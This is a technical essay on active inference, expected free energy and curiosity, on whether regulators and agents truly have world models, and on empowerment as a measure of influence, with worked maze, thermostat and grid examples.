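The average is over both states and observations, because the agent has not made the observation yet. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, show how it splits in two. The biased model P̃(o,s) combines the preferred observations with ordinary inference from observations to states, so P̃(o,s) = P̃(o) Q(s|o). Substituting this gives

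G(π) = −E_Q[ln P̃(o)] − E_Q[ln Q(s|o) − ln Q(s|π)]

The first term is low if the plan leads to preferred observations. The expectation in the second term is how much the observation would change the agent's beliefs about the state on average, which equals the mutual information between the state and the observation. Because of the minus sign, a plan that would teach the agent more has a lower G. Splitting G this way assumes that Q(s|o) is the exact posterior. For longer plans, the agent adds up G over the steps, and in the simplest case it chooses each plan with a probability proportional to e^−G.

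An agent can also gain information about the fixed parameters of its model, such as how slippery a floor is. Friston and colleagues extend this to information about the model's structure. In their simulations, the agent plays a game with three coloured balls and has to work out which rule determines the correct answer. It looks at the balls whose colours would best distinguish the rules that are still possible.

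### A maze with a cue

The standard demonstration uses a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of its two upper arms and a cue at the bottom. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* uses such a maze to illustrate how researchers could estimate a person's prior beliefs and preferences from their choices.

Suppose the agent starts in the middle and has two moves. One arm is good and the other bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. At each step in the good arm, the agent gets food with probability 0.75 and a shock with probability 0.25. In the bad arm these probabilities are reversed. Once the agent enters an arm, it cannot leave. The cue shows with certainty which arm is good. Food is worth +3, a shock −3, and anything else 0.

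One kind of agent compares fixed plans, which are sequences of moves chosen in advance. If it goes left and stays there, it is equally likely to be in the good arm, where each step is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 on average, or in the bad arm, where each step is worth −1.5. The expected preference is therefore 0, but the outcomes also help the agent learn which arm it is in. One outcome provides 0.13 nats of information. Two provide 0.23, less than twice as much, because the second partly repeats the first.

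If the agent visits the cue and then goes left, its expected preference is again 0, because it is committed to going left whatever the cue shows. But the cue resolves all its uncertainty about the arms, which is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The table leaves out a constant that is the same for every plan.

| Plan | Expected preference | Information gained | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then stay | 0 | 0.23 | −0.23 |
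| Cue, then left | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Cue, then the arm it indicates | 1.5 | 0.69 | −2.19 |

An agent limited to the fixed plans in the first two rows prefers the cue only because of the information term. It has no plan for using what it will learn, and staying at the cue for both steps would also score −0.69. It plans again only after seeing the cue, and then finds that one of the arms is now worth 1.5.

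The last row is a policy because the second move depends on what the cue shows. If the agent can consider such policies, expected preference alone favours the cue by 1.5 to 0. Adding the information term doesn't change the choice.

So the information term matters most when a planner cannot represent how it would use the information, for example because it compares only fixed plans or because the benefit would come after the last step it considers. The term is then a useful substitute for working out how useful the information would be, but an imperfect one, because it counts all information about the modelled states equally. Suppose the maze also contained a sign showing the result of an irrelevant coin toss, and the agent's model included the coin. Going to the sign and then left would provide 0.69 nats about the coin and 0.13 about the arms, for an expected free energy of −0.82. The agent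 would rank this above going to the cue and then left.

### Does curiosity follow from free energy minimisation?

Friston argues that an agent which must minimise free energy can consistently hold only one prior belief about its plans, which is that it will choose those that minimise free energy in the future. Because the agent doesn't know its future observations, it has to minimise expected free energy. If this is right, curiosity follows from the same principle as perception, and modellers don't have to add it separately.

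Millidge and colleagues object that G is not the expected value of the free energy. If one takes the formula for F, makes it depend on a plan and averages over the predicted observations, the result is what they call the *free energy of the future*:

FEF(π) = E_Q[ln Q(s|o) − ln P̃(o,s)]

This formula uses the agent's beliefs after the observation, Q(s|o), as F does, while G uses its beliefs before the observation, Q(s|π). Subtracting one formula from the other gives

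G(π) = FEF(π) − E_Q[ln Q(s|o) − ln Q(s|π)]

So G is the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain. In their view, the agent is curious because G, by definition, rewards information gain, not because the agent minimises free energy.

The change also makes G a lower bound on the expected surprise, measured against the preferred observations, at least when the agent's inferences are accurate. The free energy of the future is an upper bound on the same quantity, just as F is an upper bound on surprise. An agent that reduces F far enough must therefore reduce its surprise, but it can reduce G by gathering information without making any preferred outcome more likely. In the maze, visiting the cue and then going left has a lower G than going left and staying, although both have the same expected preference.

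Millidge and colleagues go further and argue that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would explore as little as possible. This depends on how the agent's preferences enter the model. With the same biased model as before, P̃(o) Q(s|o), the beliefs after the observation cancel, and the free energy of the future is −E_Q[ln P̃(o)]. An agent with this objective is indifferent to information, so it has no preference between the two fixed plans in the maze. If the preferences instead replace the model's predictions of what each state produces, the model predicts food with the same high probability in both arms. The biased model is then P̃(o) Q(s|π), and information gain is penalised. This agent would rather guess, with a penalty of 0.23, than visit the cue, with a penalty of 0.69. Neither agent is curious, so the main objection holds in both cases.

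They do not object to using G in practice. They also propose an alternative, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it prefers. This divergence has the same information term as G and reduces to ordinary free energy once the agent has made the observation, but it also rewards the agent for visiting states with unpredictable observations.

### A derivation with added priors

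A group at Eindhoven University of Technology replied to the objection by changing the model instead of the free energy formula. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) presented the result as a theorem, and Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) restated it as a proposition in a revised paper with the same title.

They use a version of G with preferences over states. It is the sum of *risk*, the divergence between the predicted and preferred states, and *ambiguity*, the uncertainty that would remain about the observations if the agent knew the state and the parameters, minus *novelty*, the expected information gain about the parameters. They multiply the generative model by the preferences and by three further factors, which they call *epistemic priors*:

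- a prior over plans, proportional to e raised to the entropy of the states that the plan leads to;
- a prior over states, proportional to e raised to minus the uncertainty about the observations in that state;
- a prior over pairs of observations and states, proportional to e raised to the information that the pair gives about the parameters.

Free energy includes minus the logarithm of every factor in the model, so multiplying the model by e^z reduces free energy by z. Together, the three priors supply exactly the missing terms, so minimising ordinary free energy in the enlarged model means minimising the average G of the agent's plans plus a complexity term, which grows as the agent's beliefs move away from the original model's predictions.

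The algebra is correct, but the same method could produce an agent with almost any interest. If the model were multiplied by e raised to the number of red doors on the agent's route, an agent minimising free energy would seek out red doors. This would not show that a liking for red doors follows from the free energy principle. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the priors to make the free energy split in the desired way, not to express plausible prior beliefs. The derivation therefore moves the assumption of curiosity from the objective into the model.

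The added factors are also unusual priors because they depend on the approximate posterior, which is the result of the inference. An agent normally has its priors before inference begins. Here, it has to find beliefs that minimise free energy in a model those beliefs help define. Nuijten and colleagues report that gradient descent settled on a solution in all their test environments. But the free energy no longer bounds the surprise under one fixed model, which was the original reason to minimise it.

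The derivation does offer a single objective for perception and planning, which researchers can minimise with standard methods. It can also produce policies instead of fixed plans. Nuijten and colleagues tested this in a small environment where moves sometimes fail, a cue shows which of two places holds the reward, and the agent can settle for a smaller, safe reward. Their agent visited the cue and reached the reward in all 200 episodes. The standard method, which compares fixed plans, visited the cue in 66% of episodes and succeeded in 61%. *Sophisticated inference*, an older method that searches through the agent's possible future beliefs, succeeded in 94%.

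In the same experiments, agents without the epistemic priors never visited the cue, and in a T-maze they chose the correct arm only about half the time. The cue had no value to these agents because their later moves could depend only on where they were, not on what the cue had shown, so they could not represent the policy "go to the arm that the cue indicates". An agent that plans with belief states can represent this policy and would visit the cue just to get the reward, even without the priors. In a larger environment, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, agents with and without the priors both succeeded in 89% of episodes. They could see the key and the door as they moved around, so they did not need a separate motive to look for them.

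### Control as inference and reinforcement learning

Other researchers had treated planning as inference before Friston introduced expected free energy. In *control as inference*, an agent assumes that things will go well and infers which actions it probably took. It weights each possible future by e^r, where r is the reward. Active inference uses the same conversion between rewards and probabilities but adds the information term.

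Control as inference can make an agent too optimistic. Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 1, and a gamble gives 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average reward is only 0.5. But control as inference weights each option by the average of e^reward, which is 0.1 × e^5 + 0.9 × e^0 = 15.7 for the gamble and e^1 = 2.7 for the safe option. The agent therefore favours the gamble by almost six to one. This happens because the inference assumes that things went well, in which case the agent probably gambled and won, but that doesn't make gambling the better choice.

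Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) find in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* that an agent needs a planning correction, as well as the epistemic priors, to turn inference into planning. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed the correction in 2024. It cancels the reward that free energy gives an agent for choosing its actions at random. Nuijten and colleagues also rewrite the priors as explicit entropy terms in the objective, as *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) had begun to do. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the priors to more kinds of parameters and still requires the correction. According to Nuijten and colleagues, without any corrections or added priors, minimising free energy in a model with preferences gives only a form of control as inference. This supports Millidge, Tschantz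 and Buckley's conclusion that curious planning does not follow from free energy minimisation alone.

Even the planning correction would not stop the agent from choosing the gamble if the agent could still adjust its beliefs about the outcome. Those beliefs have to stay at the model's 10% chance of winning, so that the agent chooses only its actions and not the outcome.

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues also tested the full objective on RockSample, a task in which an agent can check rocks from a distance before deciding which to collect. The agent using the full objective collected 98.7% of the good rocks and had an average reward of 4.01, while the versions without the novelty term went straight to the exit for a reward of 1. As in the T-maze, the agents used for comparison could not make their planned moves depend on what they learned. Trey Smith and Reid Simmons introduced RockSample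 in 2004 to test planners that maximise expected reward over belief states, and such planners do check the rocks.

This bears on how active inference differs from reinforcement learning. Friston and colleagues argue that conventional methods cannot learn to be curious, because the expected information gain depends on what the agent already believes. The same observation can therefore justify exploration one day and not the next. This is a good argument against an agent that uses only its latest observation. But an agent's beliefs depend on its prior and its past observations, so a reinforcement learner with enough memory could learn when information is worth getting.

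Active inference also differs from reinforcement learning in how it balances exploration against reward. Reinforcement learning researchers often add an exploration bonus to the reward and choose a weight for it. Expected free energy has no separate weight, but the scale of the preferences has the same effect, and the theory does not determine the right scale. Suppose visiting the cue in the maze carries a penalty of 1 unit of preference. With fixed plans, the cue then scores 0.69 − 1 = −0.31, while guessing scores 0.23, so the agent guesses. Dividing all the preferences by four reduces the penalty to 0.25 and raises the cue's score to 0.44, so the agent visits it.

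### Learning a world model by looking for information

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the agent the structure of its model and left it only a few unknown facts to find out. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, November 2026) tested whether the same objective could guide an agent that has to learn its model from scratch.

The agent uses neural networks to represent the hidden state, the transition function and the sensors. Only the last layer of each network has a probability distribution over its weights, which lets the agent calculate the expected information gain with a formula. At each step, it simulates possible futures, improves its plan by gradient descent, takes the first action and plans again. It leaves its model's transition probabilities unchanged during planning, so it doesn't favour a gamble by overestimating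 the chance of a good outcome. It has no value function or learned policy.

The four tasks are classic control problems. The agent has to swing a pendulum upright, drive a car out of a valley, swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line, and swing up a pole by moving the cart it hangs from. Each task requires building up momentum first, and the reward is the same everywhere except near the goal. The table shows the percentage of time in the goal region during the tenth episode, averaged over ten runs. PETS is a reinforcement learning method that plans with several neural networks. Here it also receives a bonus for exploring where its networks disagree, with the best weight for each task.

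| Task | Expected free energy | Same agent without information terms | PETS with bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Two-part arm | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Cart and pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

The agent did much better than PETS on the pendulum and the cart-pole, and somewhat better on the two-part arm. It also had higher averages than two other reinforcement learning methods, MBPO and SAC, on every task. The mountain car results are weak evidence, because a car that reaches the goal region can get stuck there, and random actions did almost as well as the best method.

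The most informative comparison is with the same agent without information terms, because the two agents share a model and a planner. On three tasks, the agent without these terms never reached the goal in its tenth episode, although random actions sometimes did. None of the futures it could simulate reached the goal, so they all had the same reward, and moving scored no better than staying still. It visited only 0.2% of the possible states of the two-part arm, compared with 17% for the full agent. On the cart-pole, random actions swing the light pole past the upright position in half of all episodes, so both agents saw the goal early and the information terms made no difference.

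These results are consistent with the maze example. Here the agent needs information to find the reward and learn how to reach it, and the benefit usually comes after its planning horizon. An agent that could plan over all its possible future beliefs might not need a separate information term, but nobody can do that calculation exactly for a neural network. In the pendulum task, the motive to explore also fades over time. After one episode, the typical information gain was 0.038 nats in states the agent had visited and 0.105 nats in states it had not. By the tenth episode, the information terms contributed only about 0.03 nats per step, compared with a difference of about 7 nats between being at the goal and being elsewhere.

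One preference scale worked for all four tasks. On the three tasks where Nuijten and de Vries varied it, the agent also succeeded in every run at a tenth of that scale. The best bonus weight for PETS, by contrast, ranged from 0 to 10. But all four tasks are small and have similar rewards, and Nuijten and de Vries expect the right scale to change in larger problems. They also gave the agent the reward function, so it did not have to learn what to prefer.

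The objective also overstates how much an agent can learn by staying in one place, because it counts the information gain at each step as if the agent had learned nothing from earlier steps. In the maze, two steps in the same arm would count as 0.26 nats of information gain instead of 0.23.

Looking for information did not help when the agent's model could not represent what it found. Nuijten and de Vries put walls near the cart in the cart-pole task, and the agent failed in all six runs, as did the other methods. Its model assumes that motion is smooth, but a cart stops suddenly when it hits a wall. Collisions made up 18% of the data but accounted for 62% of the model's error in predicting the cart's speed.

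## Does the agent have the model, or does the observer supply it?

The agents in these experiments have models because researchers programmed them in. It is less obvious whether a thermostat, a bacterium or a brain has one. Scientists sometimes cite Conant and Ashby's theorem and the internal model principle as proof that any good controller must have a model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that neither result proves this, because their definitions of "model" also fit objects that plainly don't use one.

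Even a regulator with a fixed setting can meet Conant and Ashby's definition. The internal model principle requires more. The states of the exosystem must map one-to-one to those of the controller, and the controller must run on its own once regulation is perfect. Thobani's counterexample is the suspension spring of a bicycle on bumpy ground. The ground is the exosystem, the spring is the controller, and regulation is perfect when the frame stops moving up and down. Each height of the ground compresses the spring to a different length, so the map is one-to-one. If each change in height is half the previous one until the ground is level, the spring goes through a matching sequence of lengths and then stays still. It meets the formal conditions, but only because the ground is pressing on it. If the rider lifts the wheel, the spring no longer carries any information about the ground.

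Thobani describes a rock that would meet even the requirement that a real model keep matching the exosystem without contact. The rock lies on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of the water, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock also contains a process that works as a clock, such as radioactive decay, so its position and clock state together are enough to work out the height of every later wave. If we sort the rock's possible states into those that go with a high wave and those that go with a low one, the two groups follow the waves one-to-one, although the waves no longer affect the rock. But the rock does nothing with this information, and nobody else could use it without an endless list of which clock states belong to which group.

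In Thobani's view, a genuine model makes predictions that represent something in the target system and that an agent can use to guide its actions. It should probably also run offline to some degree, as when somebody thinks through a route before leaving home. Thobani does not deny that agents need such models, and calls for a new theorem to show when they do. On this stricter definition, though, simple tasks do not require a model, since Watt's governor regulates an engine without predicting anything.

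### Beliefs for a thermostat

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* treats the model as something the observer supplies, and derives the conditions under which an observer can do so consistently. It describes an agent and its environment as two coupled machines. At each step, the agent's internal state determines its action. That action and the environment's current state determine the environment's next state and a signal to the agent's sensors. The signal and the agent's current state then determine the agent's next state.

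The observer chooses a *good set*, the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. Success can depend on the environment, such as the temperature of a room, or on the agent, such as the temperature of its body. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a *regulating set*, a non-empty set of combined states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

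For example, suppose a thermostat has a switch with two positions. Each step with the heater on warms the room by one degree, and each step with it off cools the room by one degree. The sensor signals "cold" at 19 degrees or below and "warm" at 21 or above. "Cold" puts the switch on, "warm" puts it off, and without a signal it stays where it is. The observer counts any temperature from 18 to 22 as good. If the switch is on at 19 degrees, the room warms to 20 and then 21, the switch goes off, the room cools to 20 and then 19, and the cycle starts again. These four combined states form a regulating set R:

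R = {(on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21), (off, 20)}

The *interpretation map* ψ assigns to each internal state x the environment states that can accompany it in R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

Here ψ(on) = {19, 20} and ψ(off) = {20, 21}. The observer interprets this to mean that when the switch is on, the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when the switch is off, it believes the room is at 20 or 21. To count as beliefs, these sets must also change as a reasonable person's beliefs would. The table shows what somebody would believe if they started with the thermostat's belief, knew how the room works, and saw the signal.

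| Switch | Belief before | Possible after one step | Signal | What remains possible | New switch position | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 or 20 | 20 or 21 | None | 20 | On | 19 or 20 |
| On | 19 or 20 | 20 or 21 | Warm | 21 | Off | 20 or 21 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 | None | 20 | Off | 20 or 21 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 | Cold | 19 | On | 19 or 20 |

In every row, the person ends up certain of the temperature while the thermostat's new belief is vaguer. The definition allows an agent to forget in this way, as long as its new belief doesn't exclude anything the evidence leaves open.

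The same construction works for every good regulator. Because the machines never leave R, an environment state that can accompany the present internal state always leads to one that can accompany the next internal state, which is what consistent updating requires. Because R lies inside the good set, the agent's supposed beliefs always imply that its goal is satisfied. The converse also holds, since any set of beliefs with these properties defines a regulating set. The proof covers deterministic machines, but it does not require the agent to be optimal, have a minimal memory or see the whole environment.

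The theorem is so general because it allows trivial beliefs. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it, that the world is somewhere in the regulating set, never changes. A detective's beliefs change with every clue and interview. Many simple robots fall between the two, because they rely partly on their own states and partly on how their bodies and surroundings work.

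The beliefs also depend on the observer's choices. Our thermostat has a larger regulating set, which combines "on" with 18 to 21 degrees and "off" with 19 to 22, and an observer who uses this set will attribute vaguer beliefs to the thermostat. An observer could even treat the room as the agent and the thermostat as its environment, because the definition of regulation is nearly symmetric. But the observer can't swap the two original beliefs and say that "on" means 20 or 21 and "off" means 19 or 20. Heating a room at 21 degrees takes it to 22 and turns the switch off, but "off" would then mean 19 or 20. So the thermostat's behaviour limits which beliefs an observer can attribute to it, but doesn't determine them uniquely.

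The thermostat also doesn't have to store the knowledge that heating warms the room. The observer supplied that when filling in the table. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would switch the cooler on at 19 degrees, then receive the signal "cold", which its supposed beliefs rule out, and leave the cooler on. The necessity claim therefore holds for every regulator if attributed models count, but only because attributing a model adds nothing to the fact that the system regulates.

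### Markov blankets

The free energy principle leads to a broader claim that does not involve regulation. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, hold that one can describe any "thing" as performing a simple kind of Bayesian inference if it has a Markov blanket and settles into a stable pattern of typical states. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* makes the even broader claim that the principle explains why anything that physically exists looks as if it infers the properties of its environment.

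A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates two others statistically. Let μ be the internal states of a system, η the external states, and b the states in between. Then b is a Markov blanket if

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

Someone who knows b can learn nothing more about the outside by looking at the inside. The principle divides b into sensory states, which the internal states do not directly influence, and active states, which the external states do not directly influence. In a bacterium, the sensory states might be those of the cell surface and the active states those of the protein filaments beneath it. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues argue in *The Markov blankets of life* (2018) that every living system has such a boundary.

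The argument from blankets to inference has two main steps. First, each state of the blanket has a corresponding average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Matching the two gives a map from internal states to distributions, which one can read as beliefs. Second, a system that keeps returning to its typical states must, on average, move from improbable states towards probable ones. Its average internal state therefore moves as if it were reducing surprise, as a system that performs inference would.

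Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that different papers had defined the blanket in two ways. One definition requires that internal and external states do not influence each other directly. The other is the statistical condition above. The paper gives examples of systems that meet either condition without the other, so the two definitions are not equivalent.

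The controller that estimates whether the hallway door is open gets information about the house only through the thermometer and affects it only through the heater, so there is no direct influence between controller and house. Even so, the thermometer and heater are not a Markov blanket. Suppose that on two evenings the heater is on and the thermometer reads 18 degrees. On one evening the temperature has just risen slowly, and the controller estimates a 0.77 probability that the door is open. On the other it has risen fast, and the estimate is 0.09. The estimate depends on stored information from earlier readings, so it reveals something about the door that the present reading and heater setting don't. Adding past readings to the blanket would solve this, but the Markov blanket condition concerns states at a single moment.

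Biehl and colleagues also disprove the original version of the principle's central lemma by counterexample. One faulty step was to treat the beliefs that the internal states supposedly encode as equal to the true distribution of external states because small changes in the system do not alter the divergence between them. That divergence can be constant without being zero. They do not object to models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy, so the active inference agents with built-in models are unaffected.

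Friston and colleagues reply that some of these observations are correct but none undermines the principle, because it applies only to systems that meet both conditions. They acknowledge that the early papers did not make this restriction explicit. They also accept that the divergence can be arbitrarily large, and treat this as the difference between exact and approximate inference. The reply keeps the mathematics intact by narrowing the claim. They define a "thing" as something with a Markov blanket, so the principle covers every thing by definition, but it is an open question how many ordinary objects and organisms qualify.

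In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied this question in the simplest suitable systems, which follow linear equations with random noise. The required conditions held only in a very narrow range of cases, where the agent and the environment affected each other more symmetrically than living things and their surroundings usually do. They also object to the step about average motion, because averaging over all the times the blanket was in a certain state ignores the system's history, which is crucial for predicting what it will do next. They compare this to saying that a population of organisms maximises fitness on average, which reveals little about how any one organism will behave.

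Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, concede that a lack of direct influence does not guarantee a blanket, and derive the conditions under which it does. They expect blankets to become likely as the number of parts in a system grows, if each part interacts only with its neighbours, but they leave checking whether realistic systems are like this to future work. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) defends the principle with a similar result about "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. The probability of finding one approaches 1 in systems with very many variables. Even if this holds for most real systems, it is an awkward defence for anyone who wants to use blankets to identify agents, because nearly every large system would have one.

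*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) traces much of the confusion to two uses of the term "Markov blanket". "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are tools for reasoning about a statistical model. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real boundaries between agents and the world. Scientists have used Pearl blankets successfully, but these show only which variables are independent in somebody's model. Concluding that an organism ends at its blanket, or that it has beliefs about what lies beyond, requires strong further assumptions.

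*Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* argues that a Markov blanket is not enough for agency, because a rock also has a clear boundary, which usually lasts longer than an animal's. The paper suggests that agents also exchange a good deal of information with their surroundings. A commenter replied that a rock's boundary is not very robust, since a hammer destroys it, while an injured person acts to stay alive. This difference is real, but it makes agency depend on maintaining a boundary. That is a kind of regulation, and an observer can attribute beliefs to any good regulator, even a doorstop.

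### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

One could predict a chess computer's next move by tracing its circuits, but it is much easier to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if the stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that there need be no further fact about whether it really has them. On this view the observer chooses the stance, but whether it works depends on real patterns in the behaviour. In Dennett's example, a thermostat's switch could regulate the water in a tank if a float replaced the temperature sensor, so there is little reason to say that the thermostat's states are about heat. As a device gains more sensors and more ways to respond, fewer interpretations fit it.

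The intentional stance can fit a system by accident. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. Someone could describe the rock as trying to stop the water, which it does perfectly, but it would not change what it does if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it found out that customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects.

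They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, these numbers swap, and a mouse that knows this will choose left. It will also choose left if the cheese is still usually on the right but it knows that the ice will usually carry it to the side it didn't choose.

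Further experiments show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it should also stop responding to the location of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such experiments correctly identify every decision and goal in a system. The assumptions are demanding. Among other things, agents must always choose optimally after a change, and the experimenter must be able to alter every relationship between the variables and make the agents aware of each change.

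A thermostat fails the test because it does not adapt when somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Similarly, most systems trained by reinforcement learning have a fixed policy once training stops, which generally fails, while the training process passes. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. It also means that the observer still has to decide whether the system includes the process that created it.

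The test does not show that an agent uses a model, either. Kenton and colleagues allow the mouse to learn about changes through repeated trials. A mouse that repeats whatever last led to cheese could pass, though it predicts nothing. Adapting without practice, as Richens and Everitt require of their fishing crew, is much better evidence of a causal model.

### Modelling as the mark of agency

Some philosophers and scientists prefer to define agency by what happens inside the system. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, call modelling "the hallmark of agency". The simplest agents only have to sort the information they receive into categories and use the result in later interactions. At successively higher levels of complexity, agents have feedback between their models, compare new information with stored patterns, and simulate situations that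 have not happened. On this account, a system of four electrons could be an agent. An atom may be one if we treat it as a collection of particles, but not if we treat it as a single object.

This version of the constitutive claim, that agency consists in model-based steering, depends on a very weak notion of a model. Our thermostat switch sorts temperatures into two categories and uses the result, so it qualifies at the lowest level. Only the highest level clearly involves a world model, because the agent works out what would follow from an action only at that level. If an atom's agency depends on how we describe it, we cannot use this account to determine whether a model belongs to the system or to the observer.

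*Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) tries to remove that dependence on an observer by placing two conditions on the system's own dynamics. The system must compress the details of its state into a few summary variables (*internal coarse-graining*), and these variables must then constrain the details (*downward causation*). Such a system can also anticipate its own future state and correct itself when the actual state differs. For example, *Escherichia coli* turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, before oxygen runs out. When experimenters reversed the relationship between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response.

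By these standards, Watt's governor has downward causation, because the angle of its arms physically controls the valve, but it has no compression. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data, has only compression. Large language models have both, but Horibe and Suzuki do not count them as agents because people chose their training objective. A bacterium has minimal agency because its organisation serves its own survival.

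*E. coli* is a good example because it responds to something that has not happened yet. But the verdicts still involve judgement, since the angle of the governor's arms summarises the motion of many atoms, and one could say that the governor compresses information too. The requirement that goals come from the system itself is separate from having a model, because a program can use a model to pursue a goal that somebody else gave it. Horibe and Suzuki acknowledge that the available measures of compression and downward causation are external evaluations, so an observer still has to choose the variables.

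### Telling a used model from an attributed one

Thobani's requirements suggest two experiments that are more informative together than separately. One is to cut off a system's input and see whether its internal state continues to follow the world. The bicycle spring and the thermostat both fail. If somebody unplugs the thermostat's sensor while the switch is on, the switch stays on even when the room passes 30 degrees. The door controller does better. Without a thermometer, it uses its model of the household's habits to lower its estimated probability that the door is open from 0.77 to 0.73 after ten minutes, and then gradually towards 0.60, the long-run proportion of time that the door is open.

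The rock on the beach also passes this test, so the other experiment is to change the internal state and see what the system does. Moving the rock from the beach to the seabed doesn't change how it behaves. Flipping the thermostat's switch turns off the heater, as if the room were warm, so the thermostat uses the one distinction it preserves. But it has no stored knowledge of how rooms warm up that anyone could change. In the door controller, an engineer can change a stored number, the probability that an open door stays open, from 0.9 to 0.5. The controller's forecast for the next ten minutes then falls from 0.73 to 0.42. If it also starts to heat the room as though the household had become better at shutting doors, it is using a world model.

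When nobody can examine the inside of a system, the next best test is to tell it that its actions now have different effects and see whether it adapts before it has practised. A system that learns only by trial and error will fail, but a lookup table with an entry for every possible announcement would pass, so evidence from inside the system is stronger. In all these experiments, an observer has to decide what to change and which response would count as appropriate. But the result then depends on the system, and an unplugged thermostat will not forecast the room's temperature, whichever outcomes the observer counts as good.

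## How can an agent's influence be measured?

A system that uses a model may still be able to do very little, so its influence has to be measured separately. A measure that doesn't depend on the system's goals would be convenient, because people often disagree about what a system wants. The best-known attempt is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed as a general guide for animals and robots that have no particular task. In their examples, a bacterium benefits from more sugar around it, a chimpanzee from higher rank and a person from more money, because these give them more options.

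The definition treats the agent's actions as messages to its own sensors. Suppose that somebody sees only the observation at the end and tries to work out what the agent did. The more they can tell, the more difference the agent's actions make to what it observes. Let A be a sequence of n actions and O the observation that follows. Empowerment is

E = max I(A;O), taken over all probability distributions p(a)

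One measure of an agent's influence is the *channel capacity* from its actions to its observations, which is the most information its actions can carry about its observations. It depends only on p(o|a), the probability of each observation after each sequence of actions. The agent's policy doesn't affect it, because the capacity is the maximum over every way the agent could choose its actions.

The mutual information equals H(O) − H(O|A). If each sequence of actions always leads to the same observation, the second term is zero. The first is largest when all the reachable observations are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable observations.

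### A robot on a grid

A robot on a grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. If it drives into a wall, it doesn't move. The table shows its empowerment for a single step, in bits, with two sensors.

| Position | Sensor reports the exact square | Sensor reports only the row |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | log₂ 5 = 2.32 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 |
| In a corner | log₂ 3 = 1.58 | log₂ 2 = 1 |
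| In a sealed cell | log₂ 1 = 0 | log₂ 1 = 0 |

In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put, which leaves three outcomes. With the row sensor, the robot in the open can't distinguish moving left, moving right and staying put, so its empowerment falls to 1.58 bits even though it can still move exactly as before.

Klyubin and colleagues found a larger effect of this kind in their companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). Over five steps, an agent that could sense a pushable box had up to 7.79 bits of empowerment when next to it. An agent that could not sense the box had 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box.

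Empowerment is deliberately narrower than influence, which includes effects that the agent can't perceive. For example, a neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but the patient will never know about this power if they never perceive any result. Replacing the observation in the formula with the environment state measures the robot's influence on its position, which is 2.32 bits with either sensor. Researchers use both versions, so their figures are not always comparable.

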